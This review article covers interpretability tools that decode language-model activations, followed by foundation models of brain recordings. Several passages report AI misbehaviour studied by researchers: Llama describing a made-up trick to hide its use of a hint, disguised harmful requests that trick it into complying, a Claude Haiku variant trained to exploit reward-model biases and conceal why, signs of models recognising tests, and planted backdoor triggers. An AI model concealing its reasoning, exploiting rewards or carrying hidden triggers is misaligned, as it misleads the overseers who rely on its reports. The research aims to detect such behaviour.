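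Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on behaviour that Llama-3.1-8B does not report accurately when asked. They asked Llama for the 9,950th prime number, the 9,951st and so on, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder's output mentioned the hint much more often. Llama couldn't answer these questions without the hint, so descriptions saying that it used the hint were correct. But a decoder that had only recovered the prompt could have given the same answer, because the prompt contained the hint.

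Huang and colleagues also disguised 50 dangerous requests in ways that trick Llama into complying, then asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the requests were disguised as dreams, their decoder mentioned the harmful act half the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%. They then compared the decoder with a LatentQA verbalizer trained on the same text and questions. The decoder did better on these requests even when they removed its concept list at test time, which makes the two designs identical. Learning to work from a short list of concepts seems to have made it better at reading full activations.

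The best-supported result concerns Llama's frequent mistake of answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts Llama was processing, the decoder mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. An earlier mechanistic experiment, in which suppressing date-related neurons corrected the mistake, confirms the decoder's reports.

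The decoder's account of refusals has weaker support. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests, and about half the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. A concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of the 50 cases. But the concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events, so it could well be active on many harmless prompts.

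### Rebuilding the activation from text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the design introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses the activation itself as the right answer. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and has to produce h. If its output R(z) is close to h, the description must have carried most of the information. Training minimises

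L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose h̄ has length 0.6. Always guessing h̄ would then give an average squared error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.16, the FVE is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75. When both vectors have length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the training reward in this form. An error of 0.16 means a cosine of 0.92, or an angle of about 23 degrees.

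The two copies can't start on this task directly, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation in place of a token and writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which both copies train on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and prompt Opus to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Opus's list included the need to complete the name "Joseon". The verbalizer learns to write Opus's list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Opus never receives the activation, so its lists are guesses from the text, but training on them still brings the FVE to between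 0.3 and 0.4.

After imitation, training switches to reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it reached between 0.6 and 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

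The reward doesn't require readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the second safeguard, a penalty for moving the verbalizer's next-token probabilities away from their values at the end of the warm start. The finished verbalizer keeps the style of Opus's lists, and it may also keep some of the assumptions in those lists about what information language models use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

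NLAs need much more compute than oracles. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What Anthropic's researchers did with the descriptions

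The descriptions contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and looked for other evidence before relying on them. For the carrot couplet, they tested whether the description of a planned "rabbit" rhyme matched something that Claude Opus 4.6 was using. They edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered Opus at the line break with the difference between the two. With strong enough steering, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

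A vector made from text full of mice might simply make Opus write "mouse", but another experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Opus with the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something Opus was using. However, Opus's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

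The descriptions were most useful in tracking down a bug. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. One user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and Opus still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they studied, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions drew attention to a fixation on the user's native language, which the researchers would probably not have thought to ask an oracle about, but did not identify the cause.

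Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether NLAs help an auditor. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had many odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and had learned to conceal why. An AI agent, which could talk to the model and use various tools, had to find the common cause of these habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

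The improvement is real, but the setup favoured the NLA, which read a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but not their common cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The benefit also depended on what else the agent could search. When the agent had only the pretraining data, it quickly found the documents that had taught the model about the biases, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA raised the agent's success rate when all the training data was available, a setting in which the agent mostly searched the later stages of training.

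NLAs may also reveal when a model suspects that it is being tested. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 randomly chosen tokens of the reply and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This happened on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. Making test prompts look more realistic tended to lower the rate. The percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens, so they are useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often Claude suspects it is being tested.

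Other researchers have since found more evidence that NLA descriptions contain information a model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to identify facts about a document's writer, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations on the document than when given the document itself. The experiments in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to hint at a secret word. When three differently fine-tuned copies of one model processed the same text, the same verbalizer gave three different answers, so it must have used information in the activations that wasn't in the text.

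### Text that the target model can check

An NLA's reward comes from a reconstructor that is itself learning, and the two could develop shared habits that have little to do with the target model. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, remove the reconstructor. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction v and writes a passage of text x that should produce an activation pointing the same way. To score the passage, they run the unmodified target model on it and take the best match at any token t:

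s(v, x) = maximum over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

Here h_t(x) is the target's activation at token t. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means the two are perpendicular.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one MAEM, for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B. They first trained it to imitate 8 million examples. Half paired an activation with the text that had produced it, and half paired an SAE feature's direction with passages that strongly activate the feature. They then used reinforcement learning to reward passages for their score over the last 16 tokens, which didn't require a person or another model to judge what any direction meant.

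The passages show what a direction represents by example. One prompt, which did not contain the word "bear", began a sentence about a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" and which appears on a state flag. Given the activation at the end of the prompt, the MAEM wrote about a brown bear "featured on the state flag of". On 486 activations from unseen web text, a single MAEM passage had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with its target, after subtracting the average activation from both. The best match in 10 million tokens of existing text reached 0.57.

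The same MAEM worked on features from an SAE that it had not trained on. For 89% of 512 features, at least one of eight passages activated the feature, and for about 30% the activation was stronger than any in the 10 million tokens of existing text. Activating a feature only requires passing the SAE's threshold, but for 78% of features the best passage reached at least half the strongest activation in the existing text. Failures were concentrated among rare features and those that depend on position. The MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but on only 0.1% of features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone often doesn't specify the context in which such a feature becomes active. If so, NLAs and oracles should also do poorly on these features.

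They also compared the MAEM with an NLA for the same model and with a search through existing text. In the first two rows below, another language model read eight outputs and had to pick the right concept or behaviour from ten options. In the other two rows, at least one of eight outputs had to contain a word that the target's prompt only implied.

| Task | MAEM | NLA | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
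| Concept behind a steering vector | 96% | 93% | 61% |
| Behaviour behind a steering vector | 84% | 86% | 51% |
| Unstated theme of a passage | 28% | 48% | 9% |
| Unstated step in a factual prompt | 50% | 82% | 32% |

The NLA's descriptions were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to include the right word. It also makes sense that a description names an unstated idea more often, because a MAEM passage only has to resemble the original in the ways that affect the activation.

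MAEMs may be more useful for finding hidden behaviour. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made small changes to Qwen so that a trigger such as "Norway" would make it write words like "rage, hate, destroy". When they gave the MAEM the direction that each change added to the residual stream, 85% of its passages contained at least one of the hidden words. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the MAEM never recovered the code.

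Anyone can check a MAEM passage by running the target model, which is an advantage over a description. But the check only confirms that the passage produces the activation. The reader still has to work out which property of the passage is responsible, and this is hard because the passages for one direction tend to be too similar. When a language model wrote labels for SAE features based on MAEM passages, the labels covered 38% of the other texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for labels based on existing text.

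### Where more training data helped

*Activation Oracles* has the cleanest test of how training data affects performance. It compares two Qwen3-8B oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on LatentQA and yes-or-no questions, while 60% of the other's examples were text prediction. The second did better on most measures, so variety helped even with fewer questions. An oracle trained on the full million examples did best. Across models and tasks, the full mixture did better in ten of twelve comparisons. These results are encouraging but cover a narrow range, since the full set is only two and a half times the size of the smaller sets. On the test with fictional people, the extra data made no clear difference for Claude Haiku 3.5.

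Huang and colleagues' decoder improved on practical tasks as its training text grew from 9 million to 72 million tokens. At 36 million tokens, it matched a LatentQA verbalizer on questions about users, even though the verbalizer had access to the full activations. On the most complicated disguised requests, the decoder almost never detected the danger until training reached 72 million tokens.

Longer training made NLA descriptions more informative for all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, but some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on yes-or-no classification questions over the whole of reinforcement learning. It had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs but did better on four of the five tests. FVE is therefore reasonable for tracking one training run, but it is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

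So far, better questions have helped more than longer training. Bauer and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and replaced LatentQA's questions with new ones about Qwen's own reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. This change alone raised the oracle's average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Training on text Qwen wrote instead of web pages raised it to only 0.27. With all their changes, including using activations from five layers at once, the score reached 0.44.

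Bauer and colleagues expect the largest future gains to come from a better self-supervised task, and think NLAs will eventually provide it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have tried this by fine-tuning NLA verbalizers to answer the old LatentQA questions. The resulting oracles beat one with no earlier training on activations. But further reinforcement learning did not consistently improve them, and a model that had simply learned to recover the preceding text often did as well with less compute. The new questions could still change the result.

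## How do pretrained brain models work, and do they carry over to new subjects?

Activations from one layer of a target model always have the same entries in the same order, so a meta-model can train on all of them together. Brain recordings lack this consistency. The electrodes in one monkey may pick up a hundred neurons and those in another monkey a different hundred. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (Mentzelopoulos, Asmanis and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody knows which electrodes in the two animals correspond. Recordings also drift, so a neuron recorded yesterday may be missing today.

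Recordings from patients vary even more. Intracranial EEG (iEEG) measures voltages through electrodes on or inside the brain, which doctors place to suit each patient's treatment. Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025) note in *DIVER-1* that laboratories often subtract the average signal across all electrodes from each electrode's signal, so the signal from an electrode in the temporal lobe depends partly on where the patient's other electrodes are.

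fMRI is easier to pool. Software can map each person's scan onto a standard brain surface, which gives everyone the same list of locations, even if a location responds a little differently from one person to the next.

### How one model can take in many brains

One solution is to give every recorded neuron its own learned vector, or embedding. POYO, a transformer that Azabou and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. Mentzelopoulos and colleagues borrowed the idea for a decoder that works out from a monkey's brain activity how fast it is moving a cursor. For each short window of time, the decoder does the following:

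1. It lists the vectors of the neurons that fired, with one copy for each spike.
2. It compares the list with a fixed number of learned query vectors. Each query assigns a weight to every item on the list, and the output is the weighted average of the items.
3. It passes these outputs to the rest of the network, which is the same for all animals.

The second step is ordinary transformer attention:

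Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q comes from the queries, K and V come from the listed neuron vectors, and d is the length of each row of K. The softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. With eight queries, a window with 80 spikes and one with 150 both produce eight vectors, so the output size doesn't depend on the number of neurons. For a new animal, researchers can keep the shared network and learn only the new neurons' vectors.

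Other models use a separate layer for each session, which maps the neurons recorded in that session to a shared set of dimensions. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (Bryan, Muir and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear layer for each session, followed by a model shared across sessions.

DIVER-1, a model by Han and colleagues, cuts each electrode's signal into short pieces and lets every piece attend to every other. Attention takes into account how far apart two pieces are in time and whether they come from the same electrode, so the model does not need a learned identity for each electrode. Reordering the electrodes makes no difference, and the model can process a new patient's implant without first learning anything about it.

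These designs also need a training task. POYO learns to predict behaviour, such as the movement of a monkey's hand, so it needs recordings that include measurements of that behaviour. The Neural Data Transformer, which Ye and Pandarinath introduced in 2021, instead learns by masked prediction, filling in hidden parts of the neural activity. A second version in 2023 extended the pretraining to many recording contexts, and a third is intended as a general decoder of movement.

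Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, apply masked prediction to both iEEG and spikes. They divide each second of a recording into ten pieces per channel and hide half of the pieces. For spikes, the model predicts a rate λ for each 20-millisecond bin, and if the bin really contained k spikes, the loss is

λ − k · ln λ

plus a term that doesn't depend on λ. If a hidden bin contained two spikes, the loss is lowest at λ = 2. Chen and colleagues add a second task that addresses the problem of differing neurons more directly. They take two overlapping subsets of the channels and train the model to produce similar summaries from both, so that the summary depends less on which neurons the electrodes happened to reach.

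### Why pooling brains might work

Pretraining on some brains can help with a new one only if brains encode information in similar ways. An essay in The Transmitter argues that brains have more in common than their individual neurons suggest, because they do much of their work through patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. For example, when monkeys compare two stimuli presented one after the other, all the neurons in the prefrontal cortex take part in both the pattern that represents "what" and the pattern that represents "when". Such population patterns are similar in different animals performing the same movements, and researchers can recover them from almost any sample of neurons in the population.

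In a simplified version with two shared patterns, p(t) and q(t), the activity of neuron i would be

aᵢ · p(t) + bᵢ · q(t)

Two animals have different neurons and so different values of aᵢ and bᵢ, but the same p and q. A model that has learned p and q from many animals has to estimate only two numbers for each neuron in a new animal, which takes much less data than learning the patterns from scratch.

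According to the essay, patterns are often similar in related tasks, but neuroscientists can't predict when they will be. On this account, a pretrained model should transfer well to new animals doing a familiar task and less predictably to new tasks.

Eva Dyer and Blake Richards, who both worked on POYO, argue in The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* that neuroscientists should train large models on as much varied data as possible. The "bitter lesson" is AI researcher Rich Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods that keep improving with more computation tend to beat clever solutions designed for one problem. Dyer and Richards see no reason why the brain should be an exception. They argue that neural activity depends on context, learning and chance, and no experiment can control every relevant variable, so an analysis built around one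 controlled experiment is unlikely to hold elsewhere.

The main weakness of pretrained brain models is their limited supply of data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience*, warn that scaling laws from language models may not hold when data is scarce, subjects differ and brain activity changes over time. Dyer and Richards complain that too much data never leaves the laboratory that recorded it, and call for shared archives, pooled computing and professional engineers. But sharing only helps with existing recordings. New ones, unlike new neural network activations, require more animals or patients.

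### A model of the mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos. They trained the shared part of their model on data from only eight of these mice, which supplied about 66,000 neurons and 900 minutes of responses across six visual areas.

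The model receives the video and some measurements of the mouse's behaviour, and predicts the activity of each neuron. It has four modules:

- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position.
- The modulation module uses running speed and pupil size to represent how active and attentive the mouse was.
- The core, which is the largest module, turns these inputs into 512 features at each location in the image.
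- The readout gives each neuron a location and a weight for each feature.

If f_k(x, y, t) is the core's k-th feature at location (x, y) and time t, the prediction for neuron i comes from the sum

Σ_k w_ik · f_k(xᵢ, yᵢ, t)

Adding a neuron therefore means fitting two coordinates and 512 weights, or about 514 numbers. The core's features correspond to the shared patterns in the two-pattern example.

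Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not predict every recorded response. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given this variation. A raw correlation of 0.4 with an estimated maximum of 0.6 would give a normalised score of 0.67.

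To test transfer, they froze the core and fitted the other three modules to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of data from each. They compared the results with models of the same design trained entirely on each new mouse's data. The models with the frozen core needed less than half an hour of data to pass a median score of 0.65 in all four mice, while the others needed more than an hour.

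Wang and colleagues also tested the models on still photographs and four kinds of artificial image, although every module had trained only on natural videos. With 16 minutes of data from a new mouse, models with the shared core scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches. The comparison models again needed more than an hour to do so. So the core carries over to new animals and new images at once, which is stronger evidence than success on more natural video. But the new mice came from the same laboratory and passively watched a screen, and the researchers used the same recording method.

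Saving recording time matters most when nobody can repeat the recording. In the MICrONS project, neuroscientists recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced a cubic millimetre of its brain to map the wiring with an electron microscope. They had only about 42 minutes of training data from each of 14 sessions. Models trained on a single session scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and the shared core raised the scores to between 0.58 and 0.76.

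If the model is accurate enough, researchers can then experiment on it when the animal is no longer available. In three other mice, Wang and colleagues measured which orientation of moving pattern each neuron preferred, then repeated the measurement in the model. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences in the model, the two measurements differed by a median of 4 degrees. For the 43% with at least moderately strong preferences, the median difference was 7 degrees. These figures exclude more than half of the neurons, whose preferences are weaker and presumably harder to compare.

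The readout weights also contain information about anatomy, which was not part of the training data. A simple classifier given a neuron's 512 weights identified which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%), and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). For cell type, the classifier may have picked up on depth instead, because the cell types lie at different depths in the brain and the microscope's signal gets noisier with depth. Wang and colleagues found that the weights predicted cell type better than depth alone by a statistically significant amount, but this doesn't show how much of the 32% depends on depth.

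The weights also helped to predict which neurons are connected, beyond what the closeness of their fibres would suggest. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the companion study of the wiring, reports that the readout tends to assign neurons locations nearer the centre of the screen than a classical method does. When the researchers applied the classical method to the model's simulated responses, the locations closely matched those from the live animal. The study's main findings held with either set of locations, but for other researchers who use these weights, a fitted parameter may not mean the same thing as the traditional measurement it resembles.

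### A model of people watching films

In March 2026, Meta announced TRIBE v2, a model of how the human brain responds to sights, sounds and language, and credited a dataset of more than 700 volunteers. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 of these people and tested it on 666 hours from the other 695. They chose this split partly because earlier work had found that many hours from a few people make better training data.

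Like Wang and colleagues' model, TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from a stimulus, but it uses three existing AI models to process the video, sound and transcript, and takes their activations as input. The transcript goes through Llama-3.2-3B, a relative of the models that Luo and colleagues studied. TRIBE v2 compresses the activations to 1,152 numbers for each half-second and passes 100 seconds at a time through an eight-layer transformer. It then predicts activity for each second at 20,484 points on the brain's surface and 8,802 points deeper inside. Because TRIBE v2 starts from the AI models' activations, much of its information about faces and sentences must come from those models and not from the scans.

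The last step in TRIBE v2 is a separate linear layer for each person in the training data. In a tenth of the training examples, the model instead uses a common layer, which learns to predict what people's responses share. TRIBE v2 uses this common layer to make predictions for someone it has no data on. This works only because fMRI has a standard list of brain locations. Individual neurons have no such list, so a model of them would have no defined set of neurons to predict in a new subject.

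d'Ascoli and colleagues compared these predictions with the average response of people in the test datasets. In the dataset with the cleanest recordings, the correlation was close to 0.4, about twice the typical correlation between one participant and the group. This sounds as if the model predicts people better than other people do, but the comparison is easier than that. A single person's scan contains a lot of measurement noise and personal variation, neither of which helps to predict an average. The common layer also gives the same prediction for everyone who watches the same film, so it can't represent what makes one person different. That suits its most obvious use, which is to try out an experiment before paying for scanner time.

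Predicting an individual's brain activity requires some data from that person. d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on half of each participant's recordings, at most an hour, and tested it on the rest. It scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained on each participant alone. Part of this advantage comes from pooling data across people rather than from the transformer, because a linear model also improved when it was trained on several people at once.

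d'Ascoli and colleagues next tested whether TRIBE v2 could reproduce classic localiser experiments, which find the part of the brain involved in some function by comparing responses to two kinds of stimulus, such as faces and other images. They gave the model images that appeared for one second every eight seconds, which is very different from the films and stories in its training data. The predicted activity peaked five seconds after each image, as it does in real fMRI, where blood flow lags behind neural activity. The model also identified the regions known to respond to faces, places, bodies and written words.

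They did the same with language. Comparing speech with other sounds highlighted the main language regions, and comparing sentences with lists of unrelated words showed a stronger response on the left side of the brain, as in real experiments. The predicted maps correlated significantly with maps from people who had done the original tasks.

These results show transfer to a new kind of experiment, although neuroscientists already knew the answers. The tests also did not cover a likely weakness. To save memory, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the video model's activations over all positions in the image, which discards information about where things are. They expect this to hurt predictions in the early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests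 left out this map, the map of pitch in the auditory cortex, and the region that responds to motion.

### New sessions, new animals and new tasks

Saying that a brain model "generalises" can mean different things. The least demanding is that it works on a new session with an animal it already has data on. Bryan and colleagues used 40 sessions from two monkeys to train models that predict how the brain responds to stimulation with light, which a medical device would need to do before choosing when to stimulate. When models were trained only on a small amount of data from the new session, they explained less than 5% of the variation in 16 of the 40 sessions. With pretraining on other sessions, this happened in only one. Pretraining also reduced the data needed to reach a given accuracy by 50% to 90%. This is a large practical benefit, but two monkeys are too few to say much about transfer between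 subjects.

*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new subjects on a much larger scale. It used spike recordings from 139 mice, covering 276 brain regions. All the mice did the same task, turning a wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. Models could pretrain on 126 mice, and the other 13 were reserved for testing. In the first set of tests, the models had to decode what a new mouse was doing. Researchers could adapt a model using the first part of a session, and the score came from the last 40% of trials.

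The table compares POYO, trained on one session at a time, with POYO+, a later version that Andre and colleagues pretrained on the 126 mice. It also gives the best result among the seven single-session models, including POYO. The first four rows show the fraction of variation explained, and the last two show accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Behaviour | POYO, one session | Best single-session model | POYO+, pretrained |
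|---|---|---|---|
| Licking | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Whisker movement | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Wheel speed | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Left paw speed | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Choice of direction | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| Whether the mouse got a reward | 88% | 89% | 90% |

POYO+ beats POYO in every row, so pretraining on other mice helps with new ones. Its advantage over the best single-session model is much smaller, except on licking and choice, and a plain convolutional network trained on one session did slightly better on whisker movement. However, the single-session models needed a lot of tuning to get good results, while the pretrained models needed little. For a laboratory with many animals, less tuning may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

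The second set of tests measured how well models predicted neural activity itself. In one test, the model had to reconstruct the activity of hidden neurons from the others, and in the other, it had to predict the next fifth of a second of activity. MtM, a pretrained model trained mostly to fill in hidden neurons, was best at reconstruction but worse at forecasting than two models trained on single sessions. Another pretrained model, from the Neural Data Transformer family, was best at forecasting but relatively poor at reconstruction.

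The third set tested transfer to a very different task, identifying which of ten brain regions a neuron came from. The models trained for behaviour did badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, POYO+ never scored above 0.14, even after adapting to the new mice. A small network given only simple statistics about the gaps between each neuron's spikes scored 0.52. NuCLR, a model whose pretraining was designed to find stable properties of neurons, scored 0.65 without any adaptation.

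POYO+ may have performed poorly because it learns new neuron vectors for each session and trains them only to help predict behaviour. Nothing in this training makes hippocampal neurons in different mice have similar vectors. Learning new vectors lets POYO+ accept any set of neurons, but it may also make the vectors hard to compare between animals. Andre and colleagues also suggest that keeping neurons' identities stable may be important for transfer.

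Mentzelopoulos and colleagues report more success with new tasks. They pretrained on 99 sessions from three monkeys and adapted the model to new sessions, new monkeys and new tasks with few examples. But all the tasks involved moving a cursor, so they were far more alike than decoding licking and identifying a brain region. These results and those from BrainWideBench fit fairly well with the idea in The Transmitter essay that shared activity patterns carry over between animals, and between tasks that use similar patterns.

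Most models in BrainWideBench's first two sets need some data from each new session to learn the vectors or layers specific to that session's neurons. Andre and colleagues caution that 13 test mice are too few to rank similar models reliably. The benchmark covers one species, one recording method and one task, so even its hardest tests don't show whether a model would transfer to another laboratory's experiment.

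### More hours or more brains?

If the bitter lesson holds for brain data, performance should keep rising as the pretraining data grows. Some results fit this prediction. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the hours of data per person, with no sign of a plateau. Wang and colleagues likewise credit most of their improvement over earlier mouse models to more data. But both results concern more data from each subject or session, so they provide little evidence about the value of adding new subjects.

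Chen and colleagues pretrained on much more data, from 500 to 7,160 hours, then fine-tuned the model to decode a monkey's reaching movements. The fraction of variation explained, R², rose from 0.882 to 0.914, with most of the improvement in the first 2,000 hours. Using 14 times as much data removed about a quarter of the unexplained variation. On a second monkey dataset, R² rose only from 0.887 to 0.903.

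Labelled data from the dataset itself had a bigger effect. With the full pretrained model, using all the labelled trials instead of a tenth raised R² from 0.817 to 0.914 on the first dataset and from 0.588 to 0.903 on the second. Pretraining on 7,160 hours of other recordings therefore didn't make up for having few labelled trials from the target experiment. Chen and colleagues suspect that long recordings of the same subject are repetitive, and recommend adding more subjects, tasks and recording methods. The high starting scores may also have limited the improvement.

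Han and colleagues studied scaling more systematically with DIVER-1. Their training data comes to 5,310 hours of iEEG, which is a lot for this field, but it comes from only 37 people. With so little fresh data, a model has to train on the same recordings many times, and each repetition teaches it less. Han and colleagues use a formula that accounts for this:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on unseen recordings, N is the effective number of parameters, D is the effective amount of data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. If U is the amount of unique data and R is the number of extra passes over it, then

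D = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The constant R* controls how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 10, ten extra passes over the data would be worth about 6.3 new datasets of the same size, and no number of extra passes could be worth more than 10.

Han and colleagues trained models with between 13 million and 1.8 billion parameters. More data improved results most reliably, and training for up to 32 passes over the data also generally helped, but larger models gave weak and inconsistent gains. They therefore recommend prioritizing new recordings, then longer training, then larger models. Their smallest model beat larger models from other groups on Neuroprobe, a set of 15 tests that use recordings from children watching films. By contrast, language model developers could increase data and parameters together for years.

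The same work shows how much it matters whose brains the pretraining data comes from. One Neuroprobe task is to detect whether someone is speaking in the film. After pretraining on recordings from the children's dataset itself, DIVER-1 scored an AUC of 0.770. When Han and colleagues instead used the same amount of data from adults in another country, the AUC fell to 0.710. With about 16 times as much adult data it rose to 0.840, so enough extra data made up for the mismatch. A further fourfold increase raised it only to 0.847.

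Han and colleagues gave DIVER-1 the three-dimensional position of each electrode, which improved its results when both the pretraining and the test data came from children. But when the pretraining data came from adults, the model did better on all four tests without the positions, perhaps because the same coordinates correspond to slightly different places in a child's brain.

Chen and colleagues' advice to add more subjects is therefore reasonable but unproven. When Han and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and drew it from more people, the results did not improve steadily. However, each added person meant less data from everyone, and with only 37 people, the experiment could not test the effect of having hundreds. TRIBE v2 doesn't show whether adding people helps either, because nearly all of its 720 people were in the test set.

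## Do models of activations carry over from one network to another?

Training a meta-model takes from ten GPU-hours for a small oracle to several hundred for an NLA, and most meta-models work with only one network. Developers release new networks every few months, so if nothing carries over, researchers must train a new meta-model each time and check its output from scratch. The term "foundation model" would also mean less than it does in neuroscience, where Wang and colleagues' frozen core worked for mice that were not in its training data.

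Transferring a model of activations to another network would save compute and the work of finding out which features and descriptions to trust. It would save little data collection, because activations are plentiful.

### A model and its fine-tuned versions

Transfer should be easiest after fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model and usually changes it only a little. Luo and colleagues repeated their test of rebuilt activations on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, using the GLP and SAE trained on the base version. The GLP's rebuilt activations increased loss by 0.086, compared with 0.051 on the base version, and the SAE's increased it by 0.222, compared with 0.198.

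GLP still does clearly better than the SAE on the instruction-tuned model. Substituting GLP's version of the activations lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 8%, compared with 20% for the SAE's. But switching from the base model increased GLP's error by two thirds and the SAE's by only an eighth, so GLP may be fitted more closely to the details of the base model. The test used web text, where the two versions of Llama probably differ least. Errors could be larger in conversations, where instruction tuning is meant to change the model's behavior.

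Verbalizers also work on fine-tuned models, as the secret-word tests in *Activation Oracles* found, but they can produce some generic words regardless of the model being described. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* checked for false positives in fine-tuned models, each with a different target word. Descriptions rarely named another model's word, except for generic words such as "book" and "song". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models whose word was something else, so a correct answer of "book" is weak evidence that the verbalizer detected anything.

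### Models from the same family

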